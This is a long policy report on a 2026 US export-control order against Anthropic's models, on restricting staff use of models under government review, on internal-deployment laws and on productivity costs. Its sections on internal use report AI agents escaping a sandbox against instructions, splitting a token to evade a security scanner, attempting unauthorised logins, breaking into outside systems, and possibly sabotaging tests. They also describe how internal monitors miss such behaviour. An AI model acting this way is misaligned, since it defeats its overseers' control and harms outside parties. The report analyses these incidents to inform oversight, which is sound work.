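The government might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. The act reaches some services that export controls have traditionally not covered, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is legally even weaker than the one Lutnick took.

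### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and part of its development team works from Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was worried about the precedent because the government could do the same to OpenAI.

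Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, that using a model through the cloud is not a release, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. A ruling on the meaning of release would have helped foreign staff inside the United States, even though Legion's own developers were abroad. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and by 7 July Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims without getting a ruling (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

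This makes the order hard to test in court. An is-informed letter takes effect the same day, while a lawsuit takes months, and Commerce can withdraw the letter before a judge rules. The company also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, because it wants its product back quickly.

The four members of Congress did not get a ruling from Commerce either. Their twelve questions also covered whether freely available models had the same abilities, what would persuade Lutnick to lift the order, and whether Commerce would write a public rule if it meant to apply this control generally. They wanted answers by 26 June, and Lutnick partly relaxed the order that day. As of early December, no public reply is known.

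### Would a new law close the gap?

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce much of the authority that it seemed to assume in June. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that Congress thought existing law did not cover remote access. According to WilmerHale, BIS had itself lobbied for the bill, which makes it harder for BIS to say that it already had the power. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a bill that only one chamber has passed doesn't change the meaning of a 2018 statute.

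U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers more than Chinese companies renting chips, which is how the bill is usually described. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network, to a controlled item that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The definition doesn't require the person to be outside the United States. Read literally, it would cover the marketing employee in San Francisco whenever the servers are in another building, provided that the model is an item under the export laws.

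The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it to its banking committee. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* listed three export bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, and this one was not among them. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

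Meanwhile, BIS has acted on chips without waiting for Congress. Its rule, announced on 15 November and in force since the 19th, requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose all of it. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS even claims such rentals have been illegal since 2023, and says this claim is hard to take seriously.

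The rule weakens the old cloud opinions, since BIS no longer treats renting computing power as outside its concern. But the rule does little to support the order against Anthropic. BIS attached the new requirement to physical chips and to how a data centre uses them, so it did not have to claim that a prompt is an export. It also sorted customers by where a company has its headquarters, so the rule does not target a Chinese citizen who works for an American developer.

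### What a narrower order could cover

The legally safest order would require a licence only when Anthropic gave weights or unpublished source code to a citizen of a country listed in the military intelligence rule. Commerce would then be regulating a real transfer of technology for a reason that matches the rule it cites. The employee who moves the weights might need a licence, depending on her nationality, but the marketing employee would not.

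If Commerce is worried about a level of ability rather than one company, Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical thresholds under 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet given a permanent place on the control list. Every developer could then see whether its next model was covered, and publication would also answer several of Congress's questions. A rule on outputs might be lawful too, if Commerce specified which kinds of answer it meant and which controlled items those answers helped someone build or use.

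Commerce could also exempt the developer's staff, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5 on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption, which expressly includes deemed exports. Lutnick could have granted the same exemption two weeks earlier and still kept the models from foreign customers.

Rozenshtein warns that even an order that controls only a model's weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by licensing individual employees, as it does for foreign engineers at chip companies.

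None of these orders would affect an American employee. A citizen who copies the weights to her laptop may be committing some other crime, but Anthropic has made no deemed export by giving her access. A government worried about what a model might do inside the company during a review, regardless of who uses it, would need a different law.

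## Should a developer's staff keep using a model while it is under review?

Some of a developer's staff need to keep using a model during a government review, because they help with the tests and fix the problems testers find. The case for restricting other staff depends on what the government is worried about. It is strongest for restricting AI agents that can act on the company's own systems, and weakest for barring staff by nationality.

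Letting staff use a model during a review raises four plausible worries. A foreign state might get the weights, or the know-how behind them, through an employee. The model might damage the company's systems from inside or escape from them. The developer might change the model while the government is still testing it. The developer might also use the model to gain an advantage while its customers and rivals wait.

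### Weights and know-how that could reach a foreign state

Staff can pass on the model's output as well as the weights and know-how. Just Security points out that a company's internal version is typically more capable and less restricted than the public one, so an employee could get controlled technical information from it on demand.

These risks are real, but they have little to do with a review. The weights are worth stealing from the day the model works, including after the government has cleared it. An engineer who helped train the model still knows how she did it after losing access. The best argument for acting during a review is that the testers may find the model more dangerous than its developer thought, which would make the weights more attractive to thieves. The sensible response would be to reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and to keep it low after the review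 ends. Blocking staff who can only send prompts, such as the marketing department, would add very little security.

### Damage by the model itself

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes AI systems inside companies that can change experimental code or start training runs. A system with those permissions can do harm that a public chatbot can't.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions were to post on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published its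 entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and built on it.

In the other case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner.

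Nobody was hurt in either case, but other agents did get into outside companies' systems in 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of real incidents in which developers temporarily lost control of agents. According to the paper, all of these incidents began in internal deployment, and they involved all the leading developers. Its authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of misbehaviour.

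They worry more about a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with goals its developer did not intend helps train its successor and passes those goals on, or sabotages the tests that would have revealed them. Each generation would then be more capable than the last but no better behaved. They don't report a case of this, so the risk deserves less weight than the break-ins, but it is a reason to care about what a model does inside a company even if the company never sells it.

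A restriction on employees would miss much of this activity. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. If a government took away employees' accounts but didn't restrict agents, most of the work might continue. Several of the incidents, including three that Anthropic disclosed in July, happened during tests, so a rule that allowed only testing would have permitted them. To prevent damage, a rule has to limit what the model can reach, regardless of who started it.

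### Keeping the tested model the same as the one in use

A test result applies to the version the testers had. Kwon and Casper explain that a version can go out of date quickly inside a company, because engineers may train the model further on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or make variants for different jobs. No single change looks important, but after two months the model may be able to do things that nobody tested.

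Barring staff from using a model under review would prevent them from changing it during testing, but there are less restrictive ways to do this. The developer can set aside a copy for the testers and let engineers work on others. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, would show whether the model the developer later releases is the one that passed.

The fingerprint identifies only the weights, and the same weights can do more with better tools or more computing power for each answer. Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, either change can be a reason to update a report on a model. So the developer would have to record the tools, instructions and filters around the model as well as the weights.

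A review is also meant to lead to some changes. In June, Anthropic built a new classifier for Fable 5 and CAISI tested it, which a rule against any change would have prevented. The government needs to know about every change that matters. That requires the developer to keep records, but it has little to do with who uses the model.

### The developer's head start

At least some OpenAI staff already had GPT-5.6 in June while customers waited for it. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold (2026) quotes the company's complaint that government control of access "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners. OpenAI was arguing for an earlier release, but if these are the best tools, the people who already have them gain from the wait.

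A developer's most valuable use of a new model is probably building the next one. As of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, according to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues. They also cite Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could become a durable lead once models help build their successors. Kwon and Casper add that outsiders have no say in these internal uses, even though the uses shape what the public gets later.

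A staff restriction is still a poor remedy. Customers gain nothing when employees lose access. The staff may have had the model for months before a review starts, so a 30-day pause removes only part of their lead. The worst problem is that the US framework is voluntary, so a developer that expected to lose access to its own model during a review could submit it later, or keep it in-house and never submit it. The government would then know least about the models that give their developers the biggest advantage.

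Someone who cares about the head start would do better to ask for short reviews or for rules on internal use that apply to every developer from the first day.

### What the staff need the model for

Government testers can't do a review alone. They need people who know how to run the model and which safeguards are on, and who can tell whether a strange result comes from a fault in the test. When they find a problem, the developer's engineers have to reproduce it, fix it and check that the fix hasn't broken something else. Anthropic and OpenAI both sent technical staff to Washington in June for this kind of work.

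Safety researchers also need the model. They can't use an old model to find out whether a new one hides its reasoning or cheats on its tasks.

Ordinary use also turns up faults that tests miss, as long as someone monitors it. OpenAI writes that its existing tests had not caught the failures of its long-running model, and that it noticed them because a limited group was using the model under monitoring. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to keep using its models. But Pistillo and colleagues, who are much more worried about internal use, also describe how weak the tests are. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave.

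This evidence counts against a total freeze on staff use, because a review that relied on tests alone would miss problems. It counts equally against giving a new model to the whole company just because it tested well. Letting a small group use the model under close supervision looks better than either.

The case against barring staff by nationality is simpler. Nationality is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether a particular person is a risk. Even US arms export rules contain a provision under which nationality alone does not rule someone out. Just Security describes how a company can instead screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. An American citizen may have more of these connections than a French engineer.

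A defender of the bar on foreign nationals could answer that some states pressure people's relatives at home, that a background check may not reveal this, and that a government in a hurry has no time for interviews. This is a fair argument for a short emergency measure but a weaker one for a standing rule, because the same pressure works on naturalised citizens. Just Security accepts some exclusions. The arms rules include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so a company may have to keep them out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model, though it need not keep them away from the model in general.

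### How OpenAI restricted its own use

OpenAI limited its own work with new models at least twice in the summer of 2026, citing safety and security. After the failures described above, it paused internal use of the long-running model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. This monitor follows a whole session, while the older controls looked at single actions.

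Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was of low severity. That label seems generous, given that in one missed case the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and that failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not publish how many people or sessions this covered.

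The second case involved Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, distinguishes between "High" and "Critical" models. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has reduced the risk enough. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

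OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused all internal activities with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only at High, so the rule on safeguards during development had not applied to it. This fits the earlier inference that staff kept using GPT-5.6 during the June review.

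Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. It had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

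OpenAI based its restrictions on workloads. Under a rule like this, engineers of any nationality could keep using the model if their project met the security standard, and would have to stop if it did not. For a company worried about what a model might do, this makes more sense than restricting people by nationality or job title. The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard, decided who met it and could change its mind, and outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how strictly it applied the rule.

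### Five forms of restriction

The table compares five forms that a staff restriction could take during a review.

| Form | Which worries it addresses | What it leaves open | Whom it must exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar by nationality | Foreign states, in part | Leaks by citizens and permanent residents; damage by the model; changes to the model; the head start | Foreign staff who test and repair the model |
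| Vetting of individuals | Foreign states, more precisely | People who pass and later turn; damage by the model; changes to the model; the head start | Key testers and engineers, for a short time, if checks are slow |
| Freeze for all staff | Damage and changes, if it also stops agents; the head start from then on; some leaks | Theft of stored weights by outsiders; what staff already know; faults that only show up in use | Staff who help the testers, make repairs or guard the weights |
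| Use limited to testing and repair | Most of the head start; some leaks and damage, because fewer people and agents have the model | Damage during tests; changes made as repairs, unless the developer records them | Safety researchers whose work is not part of the review |
| Open use with logging and monitoring | Damage, if someone reacts in time; leaks through the model's answers | The whole head start; changes to the model, unless the developer records them; whatever the monitors miss | Nobody, though security testers will set off alarms on purpose |

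A total freeze on staff use barely exists in practice, because once the government exempts the staff who support its own testers, the freeze becomes a rule that limits use to testing and repair.

Monitoring leaves the most staff at work, so it matters how well it functions. Just Security recommends that developers log what employees ask a model and what it answers, because an ordinary record of opened files won't show information the model generated in its answers. OpenAI monitors Astra with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. Staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

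People review very few of the transcripts that automated monitors scan. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million. Most of those transcripts are probably routine, so the low rate is not damning in itself. It matters more how often the monitors miss something serious. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) mention in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a researcher from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

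Developers can also be slow to respond to alerts. In a September incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company did not kill the run for another two and a half hours. That seems slower than the half-hour rule it had announced in August allows, unless someone paused the agent earlier. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to plant deliberate flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way by projecting fake weapons onto their X-ray images.

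On this evidence, the most defensible arrangement is for the developer to vet the few people who can copy weights or switch off safeguards, and to keep vetting them after the review. The developer would also stop agents from working outside secure environments until the model had passed the relevant tests. Other staff could use the model under monitoring, and the developer would tell the government about every significant change. This arrangement would not address the head start, but restricting staff use is a poor way to address it.

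### Which laws reach internal use?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that cover developers' internal use of models to some extent. None of the provisions on internal use specifies which employees may use a model during a government review.

California's SB 53 applies most clearly. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duties on internal use fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it

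- reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally"
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight
- protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company.

It must also follow that framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries. Lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure rules while the bill was in progress, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

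The law requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a model, but its definition of deployment excludes giving the model to a third party mainly for evaluation. So a developer can give a model to government testers, and let its own staff use it, before any public report is due. Kwon and Casper note that the law also leaves "extensively" undefined. A developer could plausibly argue that a few hundred engineers trying out a model for a month is not extensive use.

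New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase (New York State Senate text). The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the law's duty to send summaries about internal use matches California's. One small difference is that a developer in New York has to agree any other schedule with the regulator, whereas in California it can set the schedule itself. Kwon and Casper add that New York also makes large developers register, which lets the state know whom to ask but not which models they are running.

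European law is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes internal deployment in the EU, and that a general-purpose model falls under the Act once its developer builds it into such a system. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and a developer whose model was still under review would surely rely on that exemption. Kwon and Casper reply that a model already used for the company's daily work is in service. No court is known to have ruled on this, and even their reading would not cover a model used only by staff in California.

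The code of practice requires more detail, but mostly later. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a report on a model describe how the developer has used it, including to develop and test other models. That report is due when the developer puts the model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that, for a purely internal model, European regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety process, plus reports of serious incidents.

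*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and Pistillo (2025), surveyed more than 20 legal texts and concluded that some could already cover internal deployment "under specific interpretations". Laws passed since then address it more explicitly but still mostly require paperwork. Two bills in Congress would go further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

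To design a sensible staff restriction, a government would first need to know who is using the model. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access to each internal model and how senior they are, which uses the company forbids, and how long agents run without human direction. Under their proposal, developers would share the sensitive details in confidence with regulators or trusted outsiders and publish only a summary, since a full account could help competitors or help a misbehaving model evade its safeguards.

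## What does losing access to its own model cost a developer?

A developer probably loses a few per cent of its staff's working time if a rule keeps only foreign employees from a new model for two or three weeks and they can still use an older one. The loss is much larger if the rule covers the people repairing the model, or the whole company. These are estimates, because no developer has published a measurement, and they depend mostly on how much better the new model is than the previous one.

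### How the cost arises

A developer that loses access to its new model codes and does research more slowly. Its engineers can still use an older model, but they may have to correct it more often or finish by hand work that the new model would have done alone. The loss also comes early in the model's life, when companies often already use it for their own AI research, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop.

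An older model is much less help in repairing the fault under review. Engineers can use it as a tool, but they need the faulty model itself to test a fix. In June, each extra day of repair left Anthropic's customers without the product for another day. Using a model as a tool can also shorten a repair. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

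Internal tools and agents may also call the restricted model. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it goes in. If a reviewer like this runs on the restricted model, engineers have to switch it to another model and check that it still works. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told Anthropic's customers to check for indirect access as well, such as through software that automatically picks the latest model. It warned that a foreign employee could be using a controlled model through an internal tool without logging in to the model itself. A developer has far more of these tools to check and would have to work out who receives the output of thousands of agents.

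Barring employees from a model by nationality also affects colleagues who still have access. If three of the ten people on a project can't use the model, the other seven have to take over some of their tasks, and nobody can demonstrate the model in a meeting without first checking who is in the room. The three could ask an American colleague to run prompts for them, but that might break the rule.

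### How much does a developer rely on its own models?

The most detailed figures are Anthropic's reports about itself. In January 2026 a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote 70 to 90 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic later reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own count, up from below 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and a person supervises. It either led or collaborated closely with a person in more than 90 per cent of the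 work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records.

A model can write a large share of a developer's code without producing a large gain in productivity. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

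Such polls deserve some suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as negative.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers an outside measure, based on public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of proposed changes showed traceable use of AI. This is a minimum, since programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, and public projects may differ a lot from a developer's private code. The result doesn't refute the 80 per cent figure, but no outside check of that figure is known.

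The pace of AI progress has also risen much less than the amount of code each engineer merges, which is up eightfold. Anthropic writes that the length of task a model can reliably complete alone now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. On that measure, progress is about 1.75 times as fast as before, and more computing power and more researchers probably account for part of the increase.

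### What does the newest model add?

Most of these numbers compare Claude with no AI, but Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, according to Greenberg Traurig. The loss therefore depends on how much more a person could do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 than with Opus 4.8, which no published study measures.

The closest evidence comes from another company, a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of 802 developers at the firm and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

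Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so he and his colleagues compared the change in each developer after starting to use AI with the change over the same months in coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This gave their main estimate of 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which was statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

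When a developer loses its newest model, the harm depends more on when the productivity gains from AI arise than on how large they are. In a study of one firm, output rose by about 12 per cent when someone started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use. Any further jumps from new model releases could not be separated from the general rise in AI use at the firm, and a made-up release date in August 2025 showed an effect as large as the real ones. If most of the benefit comes from practice and reorganised work, people keep it when they go back to the previous model, so a short loss of access would do the developer fairly little harm. However, the link between output and accumulated use is only a correlation, because people who ship more code also use more AI.

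Anthropic's data suggest a larger loss. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier, so losing the newest model might matter a lot to an engineer with hard problems. But another copy of Claude judged the successes, the mix of tasks changes over time, and falling back to Opus 4.8 did not mean going back six months. A reasonable cautious guess is a gain of 1.1, meaning that people do 10 per cent more with the new model than with the old one, but this could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

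### How many employees would a bar on foreign persons cover?

The share of foreign nationals at each American developer is not public. The best available figure is that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as cited by Just Security.

The June order almost certainly covered less than 70 per cent of a company's staff. The 70 per cent includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom the order affected. It also describes leading researchers, while a developer employs lawyers and salespeople as well. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* confuses these groups, but the article explains that the scientist, Andrej Karpathy,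 has a green card and was exempt.

Visa records give a much lower number. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports 219 approvals for Anthropic under the H-1B programme, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That would be about 7 per cent of a staff of 3,000. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas amid AI policy* points out that approvals over several years don't show how many H-1B workers the company has now. The count also leaves out people on other visas and foreign employees in overseas offices, who needed a licence too. The true share in June was probably between 7 and 70 per cent.

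### A worked example

The following formula gives a rough idea of the working time lost:

**Lost person-days = staff × share barred × working days × (1 − 1/gain)**

The gain is the new model's advantage over the one people fall back on. With a gain of 1.1, someone who would have done 1.1 units of work in a day does 1 unit instead, and so loses about 9 per cent of her output. Take these inputs:

- **Staff: 3,000.** This is the rough headcount that the New York Times gave in June.
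- **Share barred: 30 per cent.** This is an assumption within the wide range above.
- **Working days: 12.** These are the weekdays from 15 to 30 June, ignoring a public holiday on the 19th.
- **Gain: 1.1.** This is also an assumption.

The 900 barred employees lose about 980 of the 10,800 person-days they would have worked, or 2.7 per cent of the whole company's 36,000. Foreign staff could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, so it may be fairer to count ten working days rather than twelve, which reduces the loss to about 820 person-days.

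Suppose instead that 100 of the 900 work on the model itself and cannot work without it. Those 100 lose 1,200 person-days, more than all 900 lost in the first version. The other 800 lose about 870, for a total of roughly 2,070, or 5.8 per cent.

A 30-day freeze on model access for all staff covers about 21 working days, or 63,000 person-days. Assuming the same gain from using the model, the company loses about 5,700 of those person-days, or 9.1 per cent. If one employee in nine again works on the model and can do nothing else, the loss rises to about 12,100 person-days, or 19 per cent. If only those employees keep access, it falls to about 5,100. Exempting a ninth of the staff therefore avoids more than half of the loss, and these are largely the people a government review needs anyway.

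Small changes in the gain change the result a lot, as this table shows for the simple version, in which everyone can fall back on an older model.

| Assumed gain | 30% of staff barred for 12 working days | All staff frozen out for 21 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 510 person-days (1.4%) | 3,000 person-days (4.8%) |
| 1.1 | 980 (2.7%) | 5,700 (9.1%) |
| 1.3 | 2,500 (6.9%) | 14,500 (23%) |
| 2 | 5,400 (15%) | 31,500 (50%) |

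The last row describes a situation closer to losing AI altogether than to losing the newest version. It would apply if a government froze every recent model at once.

The formula omits the trouble a bar causes for employees who keep access. If each of these 2,100 people spends 15 minutes of an eight-hour day on workarounds, the company loses another 790 person-days, nearly as much as the direct loss. The formula also leaves out agents, which can do less on an older model, and it counts all days as equally valuable, although a day's delay to the repair may do more harm than a hundred slow days in marketing.

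Putting a price on the lost days is harder still. Revenue per person-day gives a poor estimate, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a service that runs whether or not a particular engineer has the newest model. Rahman reports that the company had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by 3,000 people and about 125 working days gives roughly $43,000 per person-day, or about $42 million for the 980 days. In June the company very likely lost more from switching off two products for its customers than from its own staff's slower work.

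### Morale and recruitment

Press accounts from June describe confused and worried staff but include little about lost work. longform.social's *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026) relays a New York Times report that private group chats filled with messages when the order came. Managers had to prepare customers for a disruption while the explanation they passed on kept changing. Employees first heard that the problem was foreign companies' access to the models, and later that it was a serious flaw in the models themselves. Some asked whether the order would spoil the company's plan to go public. Six days later, employees said they were in a holding pattern.

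One Anthropic employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Another, in a message relayed by NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, wondered when it would start to feel "like they don't want us to exist". Reporters chose these few messages from a company of about 3,000 people, so we can't tell from them how common the feeling was. The messages also seem to be as much about the dispute with the White House as about the models, so a neutral rule that covered every developer might upset people less.

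The effect on recruitment could last much longer than the bar. A foreign researcher choosing between job offers has to consider that one letter could cut her off from her own project overnight. Just Security warns that researchers may go elsewhere if they expect the government to restrict their work, and names China as the main alternative. It cites a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Most China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, so American developers could lose many researchers.

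Anthropic told investors in an October filing that immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep staff, and that its public positions on AI could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Hindustan Times notes that the filing doesn't show that any such action has begun. The filing also doesn't separate the June order from ordinary visa policy. The order could plausibly affect hiring, but no published figures show that candidates turned Anthropic down because of it.

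Albergotti made the most dramatic claim, writing on the night of the order that if it became general policy, frontier models would be unprofitable to develop, and perhaps even illegal, because so many foreigners work on them at all the major developers. The worked example doesn't support this for a short bar, but under a permanent one the developer would have to replace the barred researchers or move them to other work. Such a general policy may not have been close to adoption, since the earlier idea of barring foreign staff never reached a draft of the June executive order, according to a source cited in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign* (Gold, 2026).

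### Why June is a poor test

We can't tell from Anthropic's experience in June how much a staff restriction harms a developer. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so staff could postpone tasks that needed the new models and catch up in July. They could also still use older models. It is unclear whether American employees kept their access to the new ones. The company was also dealing with angry customers and a dispute in Washington at the same time.

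Most importantly, nobody has published figures from before, during and after the ban on access. Revenue figures cannot replace this data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, but he links this mainly to weaker models and stronger competition.

Anthropic could probably measure the loss. The order came suddenly and divided employees by immigration status, which has little to do with how productive they were that week. The company could compare the work of barred and unbarred employees in similar jobs over the spring and summer, much as He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI. If American staff did keep access, this would give a fairly good estimate of what the new models added. An outside researcher would need to do the comparison or at least check it, because Anthropic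 has an interest in showing that the loss was large.

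## How do other industries let makers use a product that has not been approved?

Makers of radio equipment, drugs, aircraft and driverless cars can all use a product before a government approves it, as long as they are developing or testing it, but they need approval before ordinary sales. Most of these rules govern what the company does with the product, where it uses it and what records it keeps, with few limits on which employees may take part.

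### Radio equipment

In the United States, almost any device that emits radio energy, from wireless routers to some medical equipment, must meet Federal Communications Commission (FCC) standards before it goes on sale. An untested transmitter can drown out other people's signals. The FCC's workshop slides *Operation of RF Devices Prior to Authorization* (2016) describe the aim as balancing manufacturers' freedom to develop, test and demonstrate products against the need to avoid harmful interference.

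US federal regulations let a company experiment with an unauthorised radio-frequency device inside a Faraday cage or an anechoic chamber, which block or absorb radio waves (eCFR, *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*). With an experimental licence, the company can also transmit outside these enclosures.

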